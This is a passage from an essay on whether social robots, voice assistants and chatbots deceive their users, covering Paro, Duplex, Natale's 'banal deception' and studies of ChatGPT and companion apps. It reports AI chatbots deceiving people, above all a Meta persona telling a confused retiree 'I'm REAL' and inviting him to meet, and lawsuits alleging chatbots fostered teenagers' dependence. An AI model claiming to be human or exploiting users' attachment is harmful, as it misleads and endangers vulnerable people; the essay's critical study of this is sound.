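The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an AIBO owner, Ms Boutchia, who decided to sell a robot called Lila. When a buyer arrived with $850, she felt so guilty that she kept the robot. She told the newspaper that "intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings", but she felt protective of her robots and guilty when she played with the others.

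Sparrow allows that people may become attached to a robot as they do to an old watch, because of the memories it brings back. This could explain why Boutchia kept Lila, but not why she felt guilty, since people rarely feel guilty for neglecting a watch. Her guilt gives Sparrow's view some support. But an accident survivor may feel guilty while knowing he did nothing wrong, and we would not usually say he secretly believes he caused the accident.

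Sparrow thinks we have only a weak duty to see the world accurately, so he judges manufacturers more harshly than owners. He considers it wrong to design a robot so that people will become attached to it because of false beliefs, and says that selling one may be wrong even if the maker foresees such attachment without intending it.

### Make-believe

In his 1978 article *Fearing Fictions*, the philosopher Kendall Walton describes Charles, who is watching a horror film. A green slime heads towards the camera, and Charles shrieks and grips his chair, though he knows he is in no danger. Walton argues that Charles is playing a game of make-believe in which the slime threatens him. His racing heart is real, but he is afraid only within the game, just as a child who says her doll is ill is only pretending to be worried.

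Clark and Fischer (2022) similarly argue, in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, that people know social robots are machines but interpret them as depictions of characters, as they do puppets, actors and ventriloquists' dummies. A film audience watches Leonardo DiCaprio and follows what happens to Jack, the character he plays. On this account, Bernard likewise handles a machine and responds to the seal it depicts. He can say "it's a robot" about the machine and "he's sleepy today" about the seal without contradicting himself or being deceived about either.

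Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technologies to stage magic. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he thinks the designer, user and machine create the illusion together. They reply that this account works best for an audience that knows something about robots, and less well for young children or older people with cognitive limitations. Ada, for example, cannot be joining in a pretence, because she doesn't know there is one.

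Sparrow, in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, also treats robots as representations and considers acting out good behaviour with them morally neutral at best. He makes an exception for the rare person who can be forgiven for mistaking the robot for a real animal. Oddly, this means Ada's kindness to Paro may be a virtue because she is wrong about what it is, while Bernard's cannot be.

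Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls Clark and Fischer's view controversial, and dozens of researchers responded to it in commentaries published with the article. Some of their objections apply to Bernard:

- A robot can do things itself. When a robot greets a hotel guest, the guest may think that the robot greeted her, not that an imaginary receptionist did. Bernard may likewise be responding to what Paro actually does.
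- People respond socially to things that depict nobody. Drivers plead with cars that will not start, so a general tendency to treat objects as agents may explain Bernard's behaviour without a special process for depictions.
- People can hold two views at once. Indirect measures of whether people see a mind in a robot do not correlate with what they say when asked, so Bernard might regard Paro as an object and also, in some other way, as a creature that feels happy.

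The last objection leads back towards Sparrow, unless the other way of seeing Paro falls short of belief.

An experiment in *Are social robots inherently deceptive?* (Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate pretence from belief. It adapted a standard psychological test and found provisional evidence that people readily attribute mental states, such as false beliefs, to a robot even when nobody has told them a deceptive story about it. But a theatregoer will also say that Othello falsely believes his wife is unfaithful, without thinking that Othello exists. People who say that a robot has beliefs may likewise be describing a character.

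### An automatic response

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter saw one visitor clinging to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, points out that visitors must believe the walkway is safe, or they would not step onto it. But the view through the glass also triggers a reaction that she puts into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

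She calls this reaction an alief. It combines a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (stepping back), which occur together because past experience or evolution has linked them. Beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence, but an alief can persist despite overwhelming evidence against it. The frightened visitor need not be in doubt or have forgotten about the glass, and she isn't deceiving herself, since she will readily say that the walkway is safe.

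Gendler uses experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues to show that aliefs also differ from pretence. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were reluctant to eat from the bottle labelled as cyanide, perhaps because they were imagining that it held poison. In a later study, one label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", which gave people no reason to believe or pretend that the sugar was poisonous. People were still reluctant, though somewhat less so, to drink from a cup sweetened with that sugar, apparently because of the word "cyanide" alone.

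Bernard's alief might be "Small furry animal! Sweet! Stroke it!" If so, he is not deceived, because an alief does not involve accepting anything as true. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher describes a similar argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel. They hold that human-like cues trigger immediate emotional reactions, so a robot can use these cues to coordinate with people without giving anyone a false belief.

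An automatic reaction can explain why Bernard reaches for Paro, but it doesn't explain as well why he comes back every afternoon, or why Boutchia turned down $850 after she had time to reflect. But people can plan around their own aliefs. Visitors pay to feel dizzy on the Skywalk, and Gendler mentions people who set their watches five minutes fast to hurry themselves. They know the watch is wrong, but seeing the later time still makes them feel rushed. Bernard may return because he has noticed, correctly, that stroking Paro calms him.

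Aliefs do not explain Celia's case, because her opinion of what Paro is actually changes. Gendler distinguishes her own cases from what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between beliefs, where it isn't quite accurate to say either that someone believes a thing or that she does not. He includes gradual forgetting and changes of mood or context among the causes of these states. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a commuter named Ben learns that a bridge has closed, but drives towards it the next day and again the day after. Celia may spend part of each day in a similar state, reaching for a fish and then wondering why. At such times, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes that Paro is alive, and so to whether she is deceived.

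### Telling the explanations apart

Sharkey and Sharkey cite a 2013 study by Robinson and colleagues as evidence that Paro can improve vulnerable people's health and well-being. All three explanations are compatible with this finding. To choose between them, researchers would have to change something that matters under only one of them. The table gives some predictions for Bernard.

| Change | Hidden false belief | Make-believe | Automatic response |
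|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer opens Paro and shows him how it works | He should find it less comforting | He can go on pretending | It should comfort him about as much as before |
| He is in no mood to pretend | It should still comfort him | It should comfort him much less | It should still comfort him |
| The staff replace it with an identical robot | He should miss the one that loved him | The new one can play the same part | The new one should work equally well |

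Sparrow could reply that a subconscious belief might survive the engineer's demonstration, but then it would no longer function much like a belief. Gendler would expect a belief to show up in Bernard's bets, reasoning and overall behaviour. If he never worries about leaving Paro in a cupboard over the weekend, and a demonstration doesn't change how he treats it, "alief" seems a better name for his state than "belief". Sparrow's explanation would be more plausible if Bernard paid somebody to keep Paro company.

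More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Bernard may reach for Paro automatically and then make up a story about its day. Different explanations may also apply to different people, so finding that some people who love their robots hold false beliefs would not show that the others do.

### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher avoids the question of what Bernard is thinking by starting with the robot's signals. He defines robotic deception as the use of a signal, such as a statement or a gesture, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it and serves some further purpose. That purpose may belong to the robot or to someone else, such as its manufacturer. He then sorts deceptive signals by what they are about:

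- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell him a treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks. Critics would put Paro's apparent affection here.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot does have. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from someone while recording her with a concealed camera.

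Danaher thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He defends this with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, according to which behaviour is the best evidence we have about anyone's inner states. His partner, for example, cannot observe his love for her, so she has to judge it by what he does. He argues that if behaviour is consistent and complete enough, other evidence should not override it. If a man behaved normally, we would not dismiss his feelings because a scan showed that he lacked much of the usual brain tissue. Danaher says that we likewise should not dismiss a robot's apparent feelings merely because it is not made of flesh.

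Danaher does not claim that feelings are just behaviour, or that every signal is reliable. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see. We would have to check whether its gaze follows people and whether it can describe what they are wearing. A robot that sometimes acts affectionately and sometimes harms its user may be a false friend. If it shows only a few signs of affection, Danaher calls its affection incomplete rather than false. Incomplete affection is probably the most he could attribute to Paro, so Bernard would be going beyond the evidence, even by Danaher's standard, if he concluded from a few noises that Paro loved him as a friend would.

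Danaher's defence has two problems. One is that evidence about how a machine works can weaken the evidence from its behaviour. When a puppy whimpers, pain is usually a good explanation. Paro's noises have another explanation, which is that its makers designed it to remind people of a pet. Similarly, the rules Weizenbaum published undermined the impression that ELIZA understood its users, although its replies stayed the same. A person can make this objection without believing that only biological creatures can feel.

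The other problem is that a reasonable belief can be false. Someone who buys an excellent forgery has good grounds to think it genuine, but the forger has still deceived her. Even if Paro's behaviour gave Bernard good grounds to believe that it loved him, he would be wrong if it felt nothing. Danaher can answer that we cannot look past behaviour to check, but this shows only that we could not prove Bernard wrong.

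Danaher's argument about hidden states doesn't depend on what Paro feels. Suppose the care home has put a microphone in Paro and listens to what residents tell it. Bernard knows that Paro is a robot and doesn't believe it feels affection for him, but he is completely deceived about whether anyone can hear him. Danaher calls such deception a betrayal when the robot has become part of someone's life as a friend or companion, because it breaks the trust that the relationship depends on. In his view, critics who dismiss all relationships with robots as fake cannot easily explain why this would be worse than other digital spying.

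### Judging deception by its effects

Sharkey and Sharkey reject Danaher's conclusion about apparent feelings. They argue that no current robot has emotions, so a person who believes a robot has emotions and cares about her is deceived, whatever the robot's makers intended. In their view, whether the deception is wrong depends on its likely effects on individuals and society.

Sharkey and Sharkey contrast their position with that of Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Sorell and Draper think that Paro does not deceive people, since it can comfort them without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal, and that deception by robots is wrong only when the deceiver is manipulating people for his own benefit. On their account, Ada's mistake about Paro would not be deception if nobody meant her to make it. Sharkey and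 Sharkey would say that she is deceived, then ask how the deception affects her. Her belief may do more good than harm if it calms her, but perhaps not if she lies awake because she thinks the seal is hungry.

This makes it possible to object to a harmful robot without proving what its makers intended. But it leaves unclear how to classify people like Bernard. Sharkey and Sharkey sometimes describe deception as a false belief and sometimes as an "illusion" of sentience, and an illusion can persist in someone who doesn't believe it. The drop beneath the Skywalk still looks dangerous to a visitor who knows she is safe. The illusion alone does not seem enough to deceive anyone.

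Deception can also affect someone other than the person deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that relatives and carers will spend less time with an older person because they think a robot is meeting that person's need for company. Bernard's daughter might see him talking to Paro, wrongly conclude that he is no longer lonely and stop coming on Sundays. Bernard would then lose her visits because of her mistake, even though he always knew that Paro was a robot.

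## Google Duplex and the idea of banal deception

Someone who answers a telephone has only a voice to go on, whereas a care-home resident can pick Paro up and examine it. In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played an audience a recording of Duplex, a program that makes phone calls for users of the company's voice assistant. Duplex called a hair salon and booked an appointment in a synthetic voice full of pauses and hesitations. According to Natale's *Deceitful Media* (2021), Google added these to make the voice more credible, and the woman who took the booking believed she was speaking to a person.

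The media scholar Zeynep Tufekci called this "straight up, deliberate deception" in a widely shared tweet. Others, including Joel Hruska of the website ExtremeTech, suspected that Google had doctored the demonstration. The businesses never gave their names, the recordings had no background noise, and nobody asked Duplex for a contact number. Google responded to the criticism by promising that Duplex would identify itself to the people it called.

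If Google had staged the whole call, it would have deceived its audience about what the program could do, but it would not have deceived anyone at a salon. If the call was genuine, the salon worker is a good example of deception under the traditional definition, because she believed the caller was a person and Google knew it was a program.

Google could say that it added the hesitations to make the conversation easier, not to mislead anyone. Under the test of intention from Ward and colleagues, if Google would have left the hesitations out had the worker been certain to take the caller for a person anyway, then it added them to produce that false belief. Otherwise, the belief was a side effect.

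Her mistake was almost complete. She had no reason to suspect a program, so she was presumably almost certain that the caller was human. But she was right that a real customer wanted the appointment, which was what she needed to know.

Suppose Dora says good night to Alexa, Amazon's assistant, on her smart speaker before she goes to bed. She knows that it is a program and that it doesn't sleep. Nobody has given her a false belief about what it is, so under the traditional definition she is not deceived about that. Natale thinks this definition therefore overlooks most of the deception in modern technology.

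### Natale's case against a yes-or-no question

Natale complains that people discuss AI as either a marvel or a fraud. The debate over Duplex followed this pattern, because both sides argued about whether the program could pass as human. Natale argues that Duplex would matter even if it couldn't. Developers have long studied how people perceive and respond to machines, and used what they learned to make programs seem intelligent. In his view, this kind of deception is as central to AI as its circuits and software.

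He calls it banal deception, and distinguishes it from deliberate lies and fraud. It consists of everyday effects that work through users' perception and psychology, such as the tendency to hear a personality in a voice. His model is cinema, where audiences see movement in a series of still pictures because engineers designed the medium around the limits of human vision. Viewers know this, or could easily find out, and they enjoy the film.

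*Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) extends the idea from AI to all modern media. Natale argues that earlier scholars treated deception as a sign that communication had gone wrong. Some blamed people who used the media to manipulate others, while the Marxist thinkers of the Frankfurt School blamed the media themselves, as instruments of "mass deception" by the ruling class. Natale says both groups overlooked the deception that occurs when a technology works normally and its users are content.

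### A bush that looks like a deer

For philosophical support, Natale quotes Mark Wrathall's remark that "it rarely makes sense to say that I perceived either truly or falsely". Natale illustrates the point with a walker in the woods who thinks he sees a deer where there is only a bush. The same ability to find patterns that misled the walker might alert him to danger another day.

Wrathall (2012), in *On the “Existential Positivity of Our Ability to be Deceived”*, examines perceptual errors such as illusions and hallucinations. He traces one way of thinking about them to Nietzsche, who questioned whether "true" and "false" are essentially opposed and suggested that we might need only "degrees of apparentness", like the lighter and darker shades in a painting.

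This makes sense as a claim about how things look, since a bush at dusk can look more or less like a deer. But the walker's *belief* is still either true or false. If he tells a friend that there is a deer ahead, he is wrong. Natale himself describes the walker as deceived, which is a yes-or-no verdict. That description also relies on the broad dictionary definition of deception, because a bush has no intentions.

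The example shows why people are better off with an ability that sometimes fools them. Suppose that one such shape in fifty is a dangerous animal. Stopping to look takes the walker a few seconds, and ignoring a real animal could kill him, so he is right to stop even when his credence in danger is only 0.02. Forty-nine out of fifty stops will be false alarms, but these can still be useful, and he need not believe during any of them that an animal is there.

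### Five features of banal deception

Natale identifies five features that set banal deception apart from other kinds:

1. *Ordinariness.* Andrea Guzman interviewed people who used Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They wondered whether it was making them lazy, and whether it was rude to talk to a phone in front of others. They did not wonder where the boundary between humans and machines lies.
2. *Functionality.* The effect has some value for the user. Treating Alexa socially makes it easier for Dora to fit it into her household, and she finds it fun.
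3. *Obliviousness.* Users take the effect for granted. Someone who feels at ease with a friendly voice does not usually ask why a company chose that voice.
4. *Low definition.* A voice without a face leaves much to the imagination. Two owners may picture Alexa quite differently, and each may feel that it suits her personally.
5. *Design.* Developers build the effect in. An example in Natale's later article comes from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who noted that ChatGPT displays its answers word by word, as if spelling them out. Natale thinks this encourages people to see the program as human-like.

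Natale uses low definition to explain why voice assistants have become more influential than humanoid robots, whose visible bodies leave less room for imagination. A simpler explanation is that the assistants came with phones people were buying anyway. Ms Boutchia's guilt about selling her AIBO also shows that people can grow attached to a machine with a definite body.

Design matters most to the argument because it is why Natale speaks of deception instead of illusion. He says "deception" implies agency and so keeps attention on the developers. They do not necessarily understand their users well, and he notes that they often pictured the user as a white, educated man.

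In the later article, however, Natale says that it is often impossible to trace a feature to a particular choice by its designers, and that a definition requiring a clear deceiver would miss too much. ChatGPT, for example, displays its answers word by word. Its designers may have wanted the program to seem like a person, or only to seem fast, since a language model generates text piece by piece and showing each piece as it arrives spares users a wait.

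Natale could answer that agency is not the same as intention. A developer who keeps a feature because users respond well to it bears some responsibility for its effects, whatever she originally intended. But the same is true of someone who creates an illusion, so this is a weak reason to prefer the word "deception" to "illusion".

### Obliviousness instead of mindlessness

Nass and Moon attributed people's social responses to computers to mindlessness, in which old habits are triggered without reflection. Natale objects that this draws too sharp a line, because it implies that only unreflective people are deceived. Owners of voice assistants often behave socially toward them on purpose, such as by asking Siri whether it is human to see what answer it produces, or saying good night to Alexa as a joke. Natale prefers the term "obliviousness" because a person can be oblivious to a deception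 whether they act deliberately or out of habit.

This describes Dora better. She has thought about what Alexa is, and says good night anyway. But it is hard to say what she is oblivious to, since she knows Alexa is a machine. Perhaps she has never considered that Amazon chose Alexa's voice to make people comfortable. If so, she lacks a true belief, which is at most negative deception.

Suppose someone tells her how Amazon chose the voice. Whether she keeps saying good night would show whether her ignorance was helping to produce the effect.

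Cinema suggests that some effects would persist even when people know how they are produced. A film historian who knows how projectors work still sees movement on the screen, just as everyone else in the room does. But she is not oblivious, so by Natale's third feature she should not count as banally deceived. Either obliviousness is not essential to banal deception, or two people can have the same experience and only one of them be deceived by it.

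Natale's later work makes this harder to resolve because the audiences he describes are not simply oblivious. They know that advertisers want to sell them things they don't need, that reality shows follow scripts, and that voice assistants do not understand language as people do. Natale says they can believe in media and not believe in them at the same time.

Separating the claims involved removes some of the apparent contradiction. Someone who follows an influencer might have a credence of 0.95 that the influencer stages her photographs and 0.7 that the two of them would get on well if they met. She is probably right about the photographs and may be wrong about the friendship, but she doesn't both believe and disbelieve any one claim. There may also be people like Celia, whose opinion on a single question shifts or is unsettled, but nothing about Dora suggests that she is one of them.

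### Whether everything becomes deception

Natale raises an objection to his own theory. If our senses always leave us open to deception, and every medium makes use of this, then deception seems no different from normal perception.

He replies that deception covers a wide spectrum of situations, which have very different outcomes but share some features. The spectrum runs from fraud and lies to less clear-cut effects that people often do not recognise as deception. He adds that we need to study these effects to fully understand the obvious cases.

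The last part of the reply is persuasive. In his later article, he gives the example of deepfakes, which use AI to put one person's face onto another's in a video. He does not consider them banal deception, but they fool people because everyone is used to treating video as a record of what happened. To understand why a fake video of a politician works, one has to understand why ordinary video is convincing.

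But the reply does not show that ordinary video is itself a form of deception. A surgeon and a mugger both cut people with a blade, and a doctor who understands surgical wounds will be better at treating stabbings, but that doesn't make surgery a mild form of assault.

It is also unclear what the concept excludes. Natale says that all modern media involve banal deception to some extent, including the telephone, because it makes a distant friend feel close. But the friend is really there and really talking. If a phone call between friends involves deception, it is hard to think of any communication by machine that does not. The five features don't help with this, because they distinguish banal deception from other kinds of deception, not from cases where there is no deception.

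### What the spectrum measures

A spectrum of light orders colours by wavelength, but Natale does not say which quantity orders his spectrum. The table compares five cases, most of which he discusses. One is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted source to get money or private information. Natale also cites Jasmine McNealy's argument that social media platforms resemble phishing on a large scale, because their design keeps users from knowing how much data the platforms collect.

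| Person | What she gets wrong | Who produced the effect | Likely cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing victim | Who sent the message | A fraudster | Money or private data |
| Salon worker | What is calling her | Google | Very little |
| Social media user | How much the platform knows about her | The platform's designers, perhaps without meaning to mislead | Privacy |
| Dora | Nothing, if she understands Alexa | Amazon | None that is obvious |
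| Film audience | Nothing | Film-makers and engineers | None, and they enjoy it |

The order of the cases differs between columns. The salon worker's false belief is at least as complete as the phishing victim's, but it does her almost no harm. The social media user may be only vaguely wrong and still be harmed more than the salon worker was. Natale himself says that banal deception may have deeper consequences than open attempts to deceive, so the spectrum cannot be a ranking by harm.

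Whether people notice the deception is also not enough to rank cases. A phishing victim does not notice it, or it would fail. She will call it deception as soon as somebody explains what happened, whereas a film audience would not call film deception after learning that it consists of still frames.

This suggests that the spectrum orders cases by how typical they are of what people call deception, which isn't the same as how deceived someone is. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is no less of a bird. A bat has wings and flies, but it is not a bird at all. Similarly, Natale's spectrum places Dora's case far from typical deception but leaves open whether it is deception at all.

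Measuring deception by credence would allow for real degrees, but it does not help him with the cases he cares about most. If Dora is certain that Alexa is a program and does not need sleep, she is not even slightly deceived about either point.

### Deception or influence

One way to classify such cases is by what you would tell the person to correct her mistake. You would tell the phishing victim that the message did not come from her bank, and the salon worker that the caller was a program. You could tell the social media user what the platform records. Nothing you could tell Dora or the film audience would correct a mistake, because they already know the relevant facts.

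By this test, Natale's examples fall into two groups. In some, a technology encourages false beliefs in its users. He says, for example, that users of digital platforms tend to overestimate how much control they have. That is a factual mistake, and if designers deliberately encourage it, it is deception in the traditional sense, however banal. In the others, a technology changes how people feel or act without giving them false beliefs. "Influence" is a better word for this, as it is when music makes a film audience sad.

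Natale uses one word for both because he worries that people who look only for outright lies will ignore the risk in designs that seem harmless. His examples are Jibo, a home robot, and Replika, a companion chatbot, whose makers designed them to evoke empathy. A company could profit from those feelings by using them to influence its users' political opinions.

That is a good reason to watch the company, but influence can be harmful too. In his later article, Natale describes a risk that female-sounding assistants will reinforce the stereotype of women as helpers, which could happen even if every user understood that Alexa is not a woman. He also says that whether a technology is acceptable depends on what its deceptive effects lead to, not on whether it involves deception. If so, his criticism of the companies still holds if we call Dora's case influence. Doing so also lets us reserve the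 word "deception" for cases like that of the salon worker, who has a complaint that Dora does not.

### False answers from ChatGPT

Natale applies the idea of banal deception to language models' false statements as well as their human-like behaviour. He cites Hicks and colleagues, who argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, because its makers designed it to generate text that looks true without concern for whether it is. Natale thinks this fits banal deception perfectly, since the false statements come from the program's normal operation.

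This is a large change, because someone who accepts a false answer from ChatGPT has a false belief and Dora does not. In the 2025 study *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues adopt the second meaning. They use "banal deceptive behaviour" for the output of false, inaccurate or misleading information, whether or not the system has a goal of deceiving.

They surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, and then interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. Everyone had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had noticed deceptive answers. Of the types listed in the survey, oversimplified answers were the most common, reported by 118 people (54%), followed by outdated information (104), factual errors (87), misleading implications (59) and made-up stories (36). Half had encountered deceptive answers when using ChatGPT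 for research.

After a deceptive answer, 54% of participants carried on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Half held its designers responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT and 10% blamed users. The researchers also report that men and women reacted differently, but the p-value for this difference (0.006) is above the 0.005 cut-off they had set to allow for multiple comparisons.

The percentages cannot show how often ChatGPT misleads people, because the researchers excluded anyone who had not noticed it happening. They also fit awkwardly with Natale's theory that banal deception goes unnoticed, since a survey can count only the false answers that people caught. One interviewee, a solicitor, admitted that on unfamiliar subjects he would take ChatGPT's answer "as the truth", and he could not have listed the times this misled him.

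Some of the complaints are not about deception. One man said he never got ChatGPT's code to run, but code that visibly fails does not leave the user believing that it works. An oversimplified answer may leave someone ignorant of the details without giving her a false belief, although it can also mislead her into thinking the subject is simple.

A more interesting case from the interviews is an answer that is partly right. A marketing manager asked for a list of leading thinkers in her industry and got a mix of real and invented people. Suppose such a list has ten names, three of them invented, and her credence that each person is real is 0.95. Her total squared error is 2.73, nearly all of it from the three invented names. If someone then warns her that three are invented, without saying which, her credence in each should fall to 0.7. Her total error falls only to 2.10, because she now also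 doubts the seven real people.

With a cut-off of 0.8, the threshold view implies that the warning has ended the deception, since she no longer believes in any of the invented people. But she has also lost seven true beliefs, and she will have to look up all ten names. Several interviewees similarly complained that checking ChatGPT's answers cancels out the time it saves.

Nine of the 12 interviewees said ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it has no consciousness. One, a robotics engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." The interviewees had agreed to discuss deceptive answers, but when the researchers asked about responsibility, most reasoned along the lines of the traditional definition.

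### Deception that users help to produce

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, take up the part of Natale's theory that concerns users. They compare chatbots with "dark patterns", interface tricks that push people into choices they did not mean to make, such as giving up their privacy. A regulator can screenshot a misleading button, but a chatbot's influence may come from months of friendly conversation in which no single message looks wrong.

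They suggest that users and systems produce this kind of deception together, with the company supplying human-like cues and the user filling in the rest with her own social expectations. Their position paper offers this idea for discussion and presents no new data. It says Zhan and colleagues found that language models exploit people's habit of treating what they hear as true, but Zhan and colleagues mention that habit only as background. Zhan and colleagues' figure of 54% for oversimplified answers comes from users' reports and does not show why anyone believed those answers.

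Their main example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship, reinforced his dependence on it and discouraged him from seeking help from people around him. Narwane and colleagues say that in such cases, deception occurs as the user begins to treat the AI as an emotional partner.

That conclusion is premature, because a user can depend on a chatbot while knowing that it doesn't care about him, much as Bernard strokes Paro knowing it is a robot. The parents' allegation would be just as serious without a false belief. Describing the deception as a joint product also risks shifting blame onto the user, and the researchers acknowledge that children are less able to resist.

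They ask when assistance becomes deception, if both use the same friendly cues. The two groups of cases suggest that a warm tone is only assistance when it makes a tax form less tedious, but becomes deception when the company relies on the user's mistaken belief that someone at the other end cares about her.

The remedies they propose are better education, tools that add friction to conversations, and audits that follow users over time instead of examining single screens. Friction could help someone who has talked to a chatbot for hours without noticing. It would probably do less for someone who knows the chatbot is a machine and comes back every night because it soothes her. The marketing manager needs a way to find out which three of her ten experts do not exist, rather than an interruption.

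## Companion chatbots and what disclosure changes

Dora's smart speaker is for playing music and setting timers, and she says good night to it as an extra, whereas people install a companion app for the conversation itself. Replika's makers openly present it as an AI, yet many of its users become attached to it. *The role of socio-emotional attributes in enhancing human-AI collaboration* cites research on Replika users' reviews and questionnaire answers, in which 74% felt that its expressions of care and love had improved their mood and given them companionship. People who disliked the app probably stopped using it before researchers could ask them, so the figure is a poor guide to how everyone who tries it responds.

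Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded to companion chatbots partly with rules that require companies to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Whether disclosure ends any deception depends on what the users were wrong about.

### Four things a user can get wrong

Nina, an imaginary user, talks to her companion every evening. She can be right or wrong about at least four things:

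- *Whether it is software.* The company knows the answer and can tell her.
- *Whether it feels anything.* Sharkey and Sharkey would probably say that it doesn't, while Danaher would judge by how consistently it behaves as if it did.
- *Whether it cares about her.* Having feelings would not be enough, since a cat can feel hungry without caring about the person who feeds it.
- *Whose interests it serves.* A program without feelings could work entirely for her benefit, and one that was fond of her could still make money for somebody else by keeping her online.

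People can be right about the first and still unsure or mistaken about the rest. Ms Boutchia would have learned nothing new from a notice reading "this is an AI", and neither would the users who knew ELIZA was a program but felt understood.

Even if each mistake is all or nothing, there may be no single answer to whether the app deceives Nina. In Danaher's terms, a false show of affection would be superficial state deception, while secretly passing on her messages would be hidden state deception. Only her belief about whether the app is software is easy to score, because scoring a credence requires knowing the truth, and people still disagree about what would show that a program has feelings.

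### The man who set out to meet Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, mistook a chatbot for a person. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", believing she was a young woman in New York. She was a chatbot persona that Meta had created and put on Facebook Messenger (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Reuters).

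Bue's family gave Reuters the transcript, which is about a thousand words long. The screen gave him mixed signals:

- A notice at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The bot's first few messages pushed it out of sight.
- The letters "AI" appeared under the bot's name in smaller type.
- A blue check mark appeared next to the profile picture. Meta uses this mark to signal that a profile is authentic.

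The bot told Bue it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting. When Bue asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave a street address and a door code.

Bue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook professionally. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. He told the bot about the stroke and said he was confused. He fell while hurrying to catch a train on the evening of 25 March, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

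His repeated question suggests he had doubts. If his credence that Billie was a real woman rose from 0.6 to 0.9 when he read the reply, his squared error rose from 0.36 to 0.81. The false claim would then account for more than half of his final error, and it came when a truthful answer could have helped him most.

Bue's daughter Julie saw the same chat after his fall and told her mother at once that it was an AI. Bue's condition may explain why the notices didn't work on him, but the reply was still false. Meta has billions of users, so it can also expect some of them to be ill or confused.

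Julie thought it was fine for a bot to tell her father what he wanted to hear, but she asked, "why did it have to lie?" She believed he probably would not have expected anyone to be waiting for him if the bot had not said it was real. She objected to the deception rather than the flattery, which could have influenced him even if he had known that Billie was a bot.

It is less clear who deceived Bue in the traditional sense. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people. Meta could have failed to forbid this claim without intending anyone to believe it. But a company is harder to excuse if it knows its bots make the claim and does not stop them. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter found Meta's bots still claiming to be real people.

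Someone who read every notice on the screen would still not learn whose interests the bot served. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Character.AI, another chatbot company, says it prominently tells users that its characters are not real people. A Florida mother has sued it, alleging that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. Even if the notices convinced him that he was talking to software, we could not infer what he thought the software felt about him.

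### Labels on persuasive messages

Researchers have run several experiments on what changes when people learn that an AI wrote what they are reading. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose issues on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages had a good chance of persuading readers.

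Their analysis covers 1,601 Americans recruited through Prolific in July 2024. Each person rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, whatever the label. The table shows how much the AI label changed this.

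| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against human label, without people who disbelieved the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

The first row matters most for policy because most proposals would leave human writing unlabeled. Its interval suggests that a label is unlikely to remove more than about 1.7 of the 9.74 points, or 18% of the effect. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked, and the other four made no difference.

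The label did inform people. Without one, 31% of participants thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the message moved them just as much.

It isn't obvious that readers should have resisted being persuaded. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the texts, and a good argument for paying athletes is just as good when a program produces it. False messages might have misled readers as much with the label as without it, but the experiment did not test that.

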